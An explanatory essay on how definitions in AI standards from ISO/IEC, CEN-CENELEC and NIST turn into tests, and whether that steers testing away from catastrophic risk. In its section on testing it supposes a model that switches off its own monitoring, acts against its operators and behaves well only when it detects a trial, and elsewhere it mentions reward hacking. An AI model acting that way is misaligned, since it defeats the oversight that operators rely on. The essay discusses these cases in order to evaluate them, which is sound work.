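# How definitions in AI standards shape what gets tested

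## How a definition in a standard becomes a test

A standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes terms, requirements or methods for others to follow or assessors to check against. Standards exist for screw threads, cycle helmets and hospital software, and committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. Most contain a list of definitions. Each committee, agency and company defines words such as "robustness", "safety" and "testing" in its own way, and somebody later has to build a test on that definition. People disagree about whether the wording changes what gets tested, and in particular whether it draws effort away from the worst things AI could do.

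### Who writes the documents

A subcommittee called SC 42 develops international AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run it through JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, which send delegates. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and had 48 more in preparation, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. They include a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), a series on the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC 24029) and a management system standard for organisations that build or use AI (ISO/IEC 42001).

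The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up their own committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It can adopt an ISO/IEC text whole, and it writes its own where the international text does not fit EU law. European Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but they do not write them and cannot vote.

A JTC 21 draft starts in a working group and then goes to public enquiry. Any stakeholder in a member country may comment at that stage, even without belonging to the national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. If the text passes, each body must give it the status of a national standard without alteration, a rule printed at the front of drafts such as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*.

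Working papers stay inside the organisations, and experts may not reveal who said what. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman still pressed for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

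In the United States the main author is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST staff write the documents and publish drafts for comment. The agency does not regulate AI companies.

The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also publish their own frameworks, and no outside body has to agree to the wording. In these frameworks, each company names the dangerous abilities it worries about, describes how it will look for them and commits to safeguards if it finds them.

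### Six links from a word to a test report

The steps from a word in a glossary to a laboratory result are, in order, the term, its definition, a requirement, a measurable criterion, a threshold, and evidence. Arguments about "what the standard tests" often concern only one of these steps.

Cycle helmet testing shows how a definition becomes a test. The term is "shock absorption". In the older European test method, this meant, in effect, how well a helmet slows a head moving in a straight line. The requirement is that the helmet "shall" absorb shock at the forehead, sides and crown. The measurable criterion is the peak acceleration recorded when a technician drops a helmeted dummy head, at set speeds, onto a flat anvil and onto one shaped like a kerbstone. The threshold is 250 g, or 250 times the acceleration of gravity. The evidence is the laboratory's report. Moving from the definition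 to the criterion is called "operationalising" a property, which means turning something abstract into something people can observe and measure by a stated procedure.

In 2023 CEN's committee on head protection proposed to keep the term "shock absorption" but change what it covers. CEN's *Protective helmets* (2023), a draft test method, cites accident statistics from cycling, skiing and riding showing that most blows land at an angle and twist the head as well as stopping it. It notes that the older method measured only straight-line motion. The companion draft, CEN's *Helmets for cyclists* (2023), keeps the 250 g limit and adds a requirement for rotational shock absorption. According to the summary in iTeh's *Helmets for cyclists*, the dummy head must now also turn at less than 35 radians per second after a slanting impact at 6.5 metres per second. The new test needs a different rig and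 different sensors, and a helmet that passed comfortably before could fail.

The committee re-examined the hazards before it widened the definition, so the new definition recorded a decision that accident data had already prompted. But while the old method stood, a manufacturer who wanted only to meet the standard had no reason to measure rotation. This history can be read as a definition steering tests or as a definition lagging behind the evidence, and the AI cases are ambiguous in the same way.

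With AI, the connection between a definition and a test is weaker in several places. The first is between the definition and a requirement. According to Metanorma, a software project for writing standards, ISO's drafting rules don't allow a definition to contain a requirement, so a definition alone obliges nobody to test anything. Another clause has to use the defined term, and the verb in that clause shows whether a test is required. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company can therefore skip a test that the standard introduces with "should" and still conform.

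The step from requirement to measurable criterion is harder. Standardisation relies on test methods that give consistent results across independent laboratories. Bisconti and Galisai explain why this is difficult for AI. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, and benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching. Harmful behaviour in a language model may appear only through a long series of interactions involving prompts and software tools. Finding it takes families of tests and "red teams", people who attack the system to see where it fails, and this work is difficult to specify as a fixed procedure. Bisconti and Galisai propose requiring measured properties to stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, instead of requiring identical outputs.

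The next step is to set a threshold. A standard that covers AI in every sector can hardly supply a number, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai want sector-specific standards to set the thresholds. Until those exist, the choice tends to fall to the company under test. For example, the European draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but names no acceptable level, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN.

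### How a document gains force

A test that nobody has to run changes little, and the three kinds of document get their grip on companies by different routes.

In the EU, definitions in standards become tests through law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, states what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves most of the engineering detail to harmonised standards. European standards organisations write these at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat a product that meets the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The Commission describes this in its public guidance as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. An annex to the standard maps each clause to the article of law it supports, and the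 presumption applies only to what is mapped there. Use of the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it must produce and defend its own proof of adequacy. That gives providers a strong reason to run the tests in the standard and perhaps no others.

The European Commission reviews a standard before citing it, and its reply to the Ombudsman described the checklist it would use. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and should let a provider demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable manner. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the firm that makes it. This checklist directly supports the suspicion that standards favour the measurable, since it will be hard to get a danger with no reproducible test past the review. But the review does not confine harmonised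 standards to what a laboratory can measure. The first AI standard that the Commission cited deals with how a firm organises its quality management, because Article 17 of the Act requires such a system.

That standard also exists partly because of a disagreement over the word "risk". Europe could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an existing management system standard for AI, but the Commission found it unsuitable, citing foundational differences in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's own research centre, explains that international work has tended to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The definition of risk thus helped lead to a separate European standard, although the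 definition itself reflected this difference of purpose. Glossaries alone have no comparable effect. JTC 21 plans a guide to its key terms, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, with no presumption of conformity attached.

The United States has no general counterpart to this mechanism for AI. Companies adopt NIST's documents voluntarily, unless a government agency or a large customer writes one into a contract. The supplier must then produce evidence that it follows the document or lose the sale. The buyer chooses which parts to require, so two buyers may ask for quite different tests under the same framework.

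A laboratory's framework is a voluntary commitment. Breaking it damages the laboratory's reputation, but the laboratory can also rewrite it. The law has nonetheless begun to rely on these frameworks. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, providers are expected to maintain a "Safety and Security Framework", and DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the framework must also describe who inside the company is responsible for risk.

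### The European timetable in late 2026

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act passed. The request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards committee missed its first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

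In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. It also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, in which case JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. This could affect what gets tested, because if someone objects during the enquiry that a draft omits a danger, the omission might not be addressed until the next version.

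One standard has completed the process. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers. The Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, and the standard carried a presumption of conformity only from that date. A week later, the other standards were still in development. The draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, has gone to enquiry, and DIN lists June and October drafts of the risk management standard, prEN 18228.

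The delay in the standards also pushed back the law's duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already regulates. So for most of the ten areas, nobody has to pass a European test yet, and the tests exist only in draft.

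By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind that underlies chatbots and AI agents. It points providers to the Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### The hypothesis, and what would count against it

A recurring suspicion in debates on AI standards is that definitions steer testing toward what is easy to measure and away from catastrophic risk. The argument is that once a committee defines a property, somebody must turn it into something that two laboratories can measure with the same result, and whatever can't be measured that way is dropped. In this view, companies spend their testing budgets on what is left, because that is what earns a certificate or a legal presumption. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties, damage on a comparable scale, or lasting loss of human control over AI. It is harder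 to measure than most things because there are few past cases to count, and because it depends on determined misuse or on what a system does over long stretches of unsupervised work.

The best evidence that definitions in standards shape what gets tested would be two documents that define the same property differently and lead to different tests of similar systems. A drafting record showing that a committee dropped a danger because there was no reproducible test for it would be nearly as good. So would evidence that a laboratory cut its work on dangerous capabilities once a standard gave it something easier to do, although companies seldom publish figures that would show this.

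Several findings would be evidence against the claim that definitions shape what gets tested. Tests for catastrophic risk might have developed where no standard required them. A definition might be broad while the tests under it stay narrow, which would suggest that the cause is immature measurement science or cost. Or a test might be older than the definition, in which case the committee only wrote down what engineers already did.

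The scope of the Commission's request offers a rival explanation. According to the JRC brief, the request covers high-risk systems but leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which is where the Act deals with the large-scale risks of the most capable AI. Catastrophe is therefore missing from JTC 21's tests because the Commission left those obligations out of the request, not because of how JTC 21 defined its terms. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that "high-risk" is itself a statutory definition, and that it determined what was tested. That may be right, but if every decision about scope counts as a definition, almost no evidence could count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is more informative if it is limited to cases where the danger was within the drafters' remit and their wording determined whether it was tested.

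The unfinished European standards are a fair test of that narrower version of the hypothesis, because high-risk systems can contain general-purpose models as components. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard could require providers to analyse scenarios such as misuse of software tools or "reward hacking", where a system scores well on the measure of its success without doing the intended task. They argue it could also require attacks by a team independent of the developers. If the final texts make such clauses requirements, using "shall", the hypothesis will be much weaker in Europe. It will be stronger if they require accuracy metrics but only recommend adversarial testing, using "should", and the drafting history shows that measurability was the reason.

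## Testing: how NIST's draft standard defines it

The definition of "testing" determines whether a clause that requires it also requires someone to attack the system. NIST proposes a definition in its *Outline* (2025), a 17-page plan for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST released the plan on 29 July 2025, according to a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025).

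The plan is part of NIST's "zero drafts" project. People who work with AI standards had told NIST that the committees needed to move faster and hear from a wider range of experts. NIST collects comments from anyone, writes as thorough a draft as it can, and submits it to the formal standards process. The TEVV draft will go to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 takes it up, the national delegations can change it as they like, and NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor. A definition that remains in the final text could also be used in Europe, since JTC 21 can adopt ISO/IEC texts whole.

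The full text of the TEVV draft is late. NIST's project page, updated on 30 July 2026, still listed only its outline, although the project's other draft, on documentation for models and datasets, had come out in full that month. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Jesse Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, described the staff as working to draft concrete text from the outlines and the comments. The definitions are therefore provisional, and NIST labels them its "current understanding".

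### How the four terms fit together

"Evaluation" is the broadest term. It means determining, in numbers or words, whether or how far a system meets a set of criteria, using a defined and documented method. Comparing software vendors and checking an AI system against a standard are both evaluations.

Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, a quality management standard. An evaluator verifies a product by checking it against the specification its developers worked to, and validates it by checking it against the needs of its intended use, which requires knowing who will use it and what for.

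NIST's draft standard treats testing as a method and defines it as a "strictly specified determination" of characteristics that are "measurable and operationalized", by a procedure that is specified, repeatable, measurable, achievable and relevant. The wording draws on the ISO 17000 family of standards, which covers how laboratories, inspectors and certifiers work in every industry. NIST's examples include scoring a system on how many inputs from a fixed dataset it responds to correctly, and sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under load.

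A test is therefore one kind of evaluation, and it can serve either verification or validation. Suppose an insurer commissions a chatbot to handle claims. The contract requires the chatbot to reply within two seconds and the developer to keep medical files out of the training data. The insurer can verify the first requirement with a test, by timing the replies, and the second without one, by reading the developer's records of the training data. After a month, the insurer might validate the chatbot with a test, by measuring whether claims now close faster, or without one, by interviewing its staff about whether the chatbot helps them.

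"Verification" has a second meaning that can mislead a buyer. In computer science, "formal verification" means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. NIST concedes that this is "not generally achievable" for large models. An evaluator can still verify a large model in the ISO 9000 sense by checking it against its specification. This gives evidence about the cases examined but doesn't prove that the model meets its specification in other cases.

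### Three claims about a model

The definitions matter most when somebody wants to rely on a claim. For example, the claim that a model answers 92% of a fixed set of questions correctly is almost identical to NIST's own example of testing. The testers have to fix the questions, the wording of the prompt, the scoring rule and, because a model's answers vary, the number of runs. Another laboratory can then repeat the work and should get a similar figure.

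The claim that a model is useful to a particular purchaser needs validation, and only part of that claim is testable. NIST discusses a related concept, user satisfaction. An evaluator can break satisfaction down into detailed metrics that a computer can score, or leave it abstract and survey people. NIST warns that leaving it abstract tends to cost more, take longer and give less reliable results. The developer also seldom knows how resellers and end users will use the model, and end users, who know the job, lack the developer's technical insight, so no test that the developer runs alone can settle whether the product suits the purchaser.

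The hardest of the three is the claim that a model has no disposition to act against its operators in rare conditions, partly because rare misbehavior takes many trials to detect. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of situations, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so testers would need about 300,000 trials without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. At a rate just under that limit, a system that handles a million situations a day could still misbehave nearly ten times a day.

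Automation can make 300,000 short trials feasible. The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the trials are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet, and that the model behaves the same way in trials as in use. Nobody can list the rare conditions in advance, and a model that tends to act against its operators might behave well whenever it detected a trial. NIST says more generally that many AI systems are hard to test against some objectives because the relevant variables are difficult to specify or hold constant.

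It is much easier to get evidence that a model does have a disposition to turn on its operators. If testers build one scenario in which a model could switch off its own monitoring, run it 1,000 times and see the model do so in 40 runs, they have run a test in NIST's strict sense and found the disposition. If the model never did so, the test would show only that it behaved well in that scenario. Evaluators can add other evidence, such as attacks by experts or records of past incidents, so the claim that no such disposition exists can be evaluated in a weak sense. But NIST accepts that some characteristics cannot be evaluated as rigorously as high-assurance work requires, and that some objectives cannot be turned into testable criteria at all. At present, neither testing nor evaluation can provide high assurance that a model will never turn on its operators.

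NIST's own example of an objective that TEVV methods may never fully address is "ethical behavior", where people disagree about the goal itself. NIST also gives more widely applicable reasons to be modest about what testing can achieve. Evaluators usually manage complexity by checking each part of a system separately, which works badly when the parts affect one another unpredictably. The number of situations worth checking grows much faster than testing budgets. Results also go out of date as the system or its surroundings change.

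The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies support, compares a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Nobody can formally verify either one, but the X-ray program has narrow inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so writing test requirements for it is fairly simple. With a general-purpose model, it is much harder to say beforehand which abilities and dangers to look for. On this account, the difficulty of listing what to test for is a bigger obstacle than the lack of mathematical proof.

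### Repeatable tests that measure the wrong thing

A procedure can fully meet NIST's definition and still mislead. Two examiners who count the words in an essay will always agree on the total, but the total is a poor measure of how good the essay is. The count has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the NIST centre that evaluates leading models, Keller, Steed and Bergman give an example from mathematics, where developers claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured its accuracy at answering maths problems.

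A model can answer benchmark questions correctly without reasoning if it has already seen the answers. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts open AI models, raised this problem, known as contamination, in its comments to NIST. It cited analyses in which public sources contained about 3% of a benchmark's questions and performance dropped by 15% once researchers removed the leaked material. A contaminated benchmark is still repeatable, since every laboratory that runs it will get the same inflated score. Hugging Face suggested checks that go beyond repetition, such as reordering the answer options or turning a multiple-choice question into a fill-in-the-blank one. If the score falls, the model has probably learned the format or the answers.

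How much this matters depends on the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), researchers from MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech advise evaluators to decide first whether a claim concerns a criterion, roughly an outcome they can observe directly, or a construct, an abstract property they have to infer. For example, a model's score of 92% on a set of questions is enough to support the criterion claim "It scored 92% on these questions", but using that score to support the construct claim "It reasons well" requires further argument.

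NIST gives an example closer to safety. An organisation wants to know whether its AI system is secure, but it defines security as the security of the model alone. Even excellent tests would then miss the servers, accounts and software around the model, so the findings would not reflect the security of the whole system. The definition caused this gap, since an attack on the servers is no harder to test than an attack on the model.

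NIST also describes how standards could come to favour what is easy to measure. It writes that simplifying a concept may make results more reliable, but evaluators learn less about the system and validity can suffer. It adds that leaving a concept abstract can harm validity too. Good average results can also hide poor worst-case performance, and catastrophic risk depends mostly on the worst case. Keller and colleagues list as an open question which methods can distinguish a system's worst-case performance from its average reliability.

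### The uses of "red teaming"

NIST says that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict both with other uses in AI and with usage in other fields, and that it will avoid this inconsistency in its draft. It does not list the conflicting meanings. In computer security, a red team simulates a real attack on an organisation, often while a "blue team" defends it. In AI, people also use the term for typing prompts into a chatbot to draw out harmful replies, and sometimes for running a fixed list of such prompts automatically.

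Under NIST's definition, the fixed list is a test because another laboratory can run it again. An open-ended attack by experts would usually not qualify, because the experts change their approach as they learn what works. But they are more likely to find a danger that nobody had thought of. When a company reports that it "red teamed" a model, a reader can't tell which of the two it did.

*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats red teaming as part of AI TEVV, and AI TEVV as part of the TEVV that engineers have applied to ordinary software for more than four decades. It aims to stop AI evaluators from reinventing established methods. Hugging Face wanted NIST to distinguish more clearly between AI TEVV and traditional software testing, because traditional tests check predictable outputs against a specification, whereas an AI system's outputs vary and depend on context.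 CISA's view makes sense for an AI system's infrastructure and access controls, but Hugging Face seems to have the better case for the model's own behaviour, because there is often no specification to check it against.

### What the commenters wanted

The industry comments, submitted by the 12 September 2025 deadline, do not look like an attempt to keep testing easy. TechNet (2025), a lobby group of technology executives, objected that NIST had left adversarial methods to an appendix. It wanted the body of the standard to make them a core step for high-risk systems. It also asked for "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together to find and fix flaws, and for a section on AI agents. That section would give guidance on evaluating long-term planning, "goal alignment" and whether an agent keeps to its intended objectives under attack. These topics come close to the claim about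 acting against operators.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made eight requests, all of which also appear in TechNet's letter, some in nearly the same words. The two letters are therefore weaker evidence of broad consensus than two independent analyses would be.

The Chamber left out TechNet's request for a library of standard metrics. TechNet complained that organisations default to simple measures such as accuracy, and argued that a standard should supply mathematically defined metrics for each kind of risk. This would make results easier to compare, but it could also lead organisations to focus even more on what is easy to measure, because a risk without a good metric would have a thin entry in the library or none. TechNet said the library need not be a rigid checklist, but buyers who are short of time may well use it as one.

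The Frontier Model Forum asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It wanted guidance on threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm, and by what steps, before designing a test. It also wanted evaluators to bring in specialists, such as virologists with laboratory experience, and to measure marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. The Forum's members already do much of this under their own frameworks, so the appendix would make existing company practice part of an international standard.

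Hugging Face made the most basic objection, that evaluation is broader than TEVV. It listed benchmarking, safety evaluations, measurement of underlying abilities, exploratory probing for unexpected behaviour and studies of real-world impact, and asked NIST to present TEVV as one approach among them. NIST's "evaluation" already covers surveys, interviews and benchmarks, but NIST defines it as determining whether a system meets a set of criteria, and someone probing a model for unexpected behaviour doesn't have such criteria yet. TechNet similarly asked NIST to separate assurance, which confirms that a system meets stated requirements, from "adversarial discovery", which looks for unknown flaws.

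### The TEVV-Athlon draft

While the zero draft was still an outline, NIST published a longer guide to designing evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). NIST opened this draft report, numbered NIST AI 200-2, for comment from 7 August to 6 October 2026. It presents the report as a response to the call for a TEVV methodology in its AI Risk Management Framework, the agency's general guide to managing AI risk.

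The method has four stages, according to a consultant's commentary, *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026). An organisation first states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them ("articulate and organize"). It then decides what to measure and how ("define and construct"), runs the assessment ("apply and measure"), and works out what the results mean for its decision ("synthesize and interrogate"). The product is a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of "Events" and "Tools" that yield data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST's draft includes an example. For the insurer's chatbot, such an assessment might combine a scored list of questions with a trial among claims staff and interviews afterwards.

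Marks reports that the draft recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing, and discusses Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. He still expects problems, because he thinks auditors and regulators will press for a standard version of the draft's assessment. He has learned from years of technology risk assessments that organisations can get very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is consistent with the incentives.

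The August draft also shows how hard it is to use the word "testing" strictly. NIST describes the whole assembly as a way in which systems "are tested", apparently including methods that the outline would call evaluation. NIST also asks the public for definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, a year after proposing its own.

### Whether a broad "evaluation" is enough

A defender of the outline can reply that a narrow meaning of "testing" does no harm as long as "evaluation" stays broad. It may even help, because a company that says it "tested" for something would have to show a procedure that others can repeat. NIST's later work gives this reply some support. In November 2026 the agency asked for comments on a draft described in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the federal government's new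 term for AI. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from AI, for example in laboratory biology, and a fixed set of questions cannot measure it well.

Early in 2026, NIST sought comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers the kind of evaluation closest to NIST's strict definition of testing. The uplift draft followed within the year. This order fits the suspicion that measurable things get attention first, but it fits equally well with an agency starting where methods are most mature.

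NIST's broad definition of evaluation matters less when other people use the word "testing" without it. A purchasing contract might ask a supplier for "test results", and the European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards asks for reproducible tests. A supplier could meet such a demand with an accuracy score. This is only a prediction so far, because the standard does not yet exist. NIST also took the strict sense of "testing" from older laboratory standards, so if it does narrow what suppliers report, the cause will be a usage that predates AI.

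"Evaluation" is also narrower than the reply assumes, because it starts from the objectives of whoever commissions it. The outline's typical concerns include security, injuries, privacy and deliberate misuse, but not a system that acts against its operators. An organisation can add that danger to the list, but one that doesn't could follow the whole framework carefully and never look for it. The JRC brief similarly criticised international standards for protecting the aims of the organisation that uses AI. This starting point probably matters more for catastrophic risk than the definition of testing does.

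One of the outline's documentation plans would help with both problems. NIST wants evaluation reports to state what the evaluators could and could not measure, and why they put one objective ahead of another. If SC 42 makes this a requirement by using "shall", a supplier that reports 92% accuracy will have to state in the same document whether anyone could measure how the model behaves in rare conditions.

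## Trustworthiness: a list of properties in ISO and NIST documents

A supplier that publishes an accuracy score usually wants buyers to conclude more broadly that its system is trustworthy. Standards bodies define trustworthiness with a general formula, a list of properties, or both. The lists affect testing because an organisation that wants to show its AI is trustworthy will tend to test for the properties on whichever list it has adopted.

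ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition appears in SC 42's technical report *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 24028, 2020) and in a 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. The 2020 report gives 12 characteristics as examples, from reliability to usability, with a note that the applicable characteristics vary by sector, product, data and technology.

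Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework's second part divides an organisation's work on risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST took several of its definitions, including those of accuracy, reliability and robustness, from TS 5723.

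Europe has a third list. In 2024, JTC 21 declined to develop its trustworthiness standard jointly with ISO/IEC. According to ETUC, it cited the specific features of the European context. Its own "AI trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, addresses five items in the Commission's request. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists them as record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

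JTC 21 first planned two documents. On the project pages of ISS, the Serbian standards body, Part 1 covers the framework itself, logging, transparency and human oversight (ISS (2025)), and Part 2 covers accuracy and robustness (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025)). The committee has since given each of the five subjects its own part. The German project page for Part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, still has a title about accuracy and robustness, but its abstract is about transparency.

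| Property | ISO/IEC, 2020 report | NIST framework | European drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Listed | Listed | Not a part |
| Security, resilience | Listed | Listed | Not a part |
| Reliability | Listed | Listed, with validity | Not a part |
| Accuracy | Not listed | Under validity and reliability | Part 4 |
| Robustness | Not listed | Under validity and reliability | Part 5 |
| Transparency | Listed | Listed, with accountability | Part 2 |
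| Accountability | Listed | Listed | Not a part |
| Explainability | Not listed | Listed | Not a part |
| Privacy | Listed | Listed | Not a part |
| Fairness | Not listed | Listed | Not a part |
| Human oversight | Not listed | Partly, under safety | Part 3 |
| Logging | Not listed | Not listed | Part 1 |
| Availability, integrity | Listed | Under security | Not a part |
| Authenticity, quality, usability | Listed | Not listed | Not a part |

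Some of the apparent gaps are covered elsewhere. Safety has no part of its own in the European framework because a separate standard on risk management deals with it, and cybersecurity also has its own standard. The ISO/IEC report has a passage on controllability and points where a human can intervene, although controllability is not among its 12 examples.

None of the three lists has an entry for catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. An evaluator could still test for both under existing entries, although the lists don't require it. NIST's discussion of resilience covers abuse and misuse of a model, and its discussion of safety mentions the ability to shut down a system that deviates from its intended function.

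### What counts as verifiable

The glossary in the ISO/IEC report uses "verification" much as NIST's outline does, to mean checking a system against specified requirements, and it requires objective evidence. So the expectation has to be written down as a requirement, and somebody has to be able to produce evidence about it. Neither step has to involve a number. The same glossary calls trustworthiness an attribute, which is a property that people or machines can distinguish "quantitatively or qualitatively". An engineer who presses the off switch and watches the system stop has verified something, and so has an auditor who reads the access records. Verification is therefore much broader than "testing" in NIST's strict sense.

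The glossary defines trust separately from trustworthiness, as a user's or other stakeholder's degree of confidence that a system will behave as intended. Millions of people may trust a chatbot without anyone having verified that it deserves their trust, so popularity does not count as evidence of trustworthiness.

The definition is harder to apply to a system that behaves well when nobody can demonstrate that it always will. Members of the public are stakeholders, and they presumably expect an AI model not to help anyone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. If a model never would, but no available method can show this, then on a strict reading of the definition the model is not trustworthy in that respect, and its developer should say so. On a looser reading, the developer drops the expectation because nobody can verify it, and calls the model trustworthy based on everything else.

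The ISO/IEC report is closer to the strict reading, since it says that the characteristics that apply "need verification". But it doesn't settle who decides which characteristics apply, and a company in a hurry to sell would have a reason to prefer the looser reading. The report also excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, so it sets no minimum that a system must meet before its developer can call it trustworthy.

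One attempt to build tests on this definition suggests that "verifiable" need not exclude catastrophic risk. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) derives eight dimensions from the TS 5723 definition: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. The safety dimension includes misuse and dangerous capabilities, but the paper's table of representative benchmarks for language models has rows for adversarial attacks and toxic text and none for dangerous capabilities. This gap between the definition and the benchmarks seems to come more from immature measurement than from wording. However, this is a single framework from one Canadian institute, and its designers have not yet validated it in real deployments.

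### From three properties to three measurements

TS 5723 defines transparency as presenting information in an open, comprehensive, accessible, clear and understandable way. The 2020 ISO/IEC report surveys approaches to transparency and ways to evaluate explanations, but it sets no levels, so someone else has to supply the criterion. Raza and colleagues break transparency into the clarity of a model's documentation, the quality of its explanations and the trustworthiness of the confidence it reports.

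Confidence is the easiest of these to turn into a number. Calibration error compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. If a model assigns 90% probability to each answer in a group and gets 70% of them right, the gap is 20 percentage points. The calculation requires the model's internal probabilities, which commercial services provide to varying degrees. A well-calibrated model could still come with documentation that no customer can follow, so an evaluator who reported only calibration error would have measured a small part of what TS 5723 means by transparency.

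NIST comes closer to specifying a measurement for accuracy, which it defines as the closeness of results to true or accepted values. It recommends looking at false positives and false negatives, at how people perform together with the system, and at whether results hold outside the training conditions. The test set should represent expected use, and evaluators may break the results down by segment, which can reveal differences that don't show in the overall figure. For example, a tool for reading scans that is right for 95% of patients overall could be right for only 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of the patients and nearly 97% of the rest.

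NIST's framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so two hospitals could follow it faithfully, buy the same tool and disagree about whether the tool is accurate enough.

The European draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, turns a property into a requirement most directly. A system "shall" have the technical capability to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs, based partly on what could go wrong. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The test is whether an authority or the provider can establish from the logs that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose, so the evidence is closer to a yes or no than to a score.

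Logs of this kind help investigators explain a failure afterwards, which is of limited use if the failure is a catastrophe. They might also give some warning, since the events the draft describes include changes in performance and in security status.

The draft's list of terms does not define trustworthiness, even though the word is in the title. Its scope no longer includes the "method to contextualize" requirements for particular stakeholders and domains that the two-part version promised. The Commission's request, which follows the requirements of the AI Act, determined what the five parts cover, so it would be hard to argue that a definition of trustworthiness shapes these tests.

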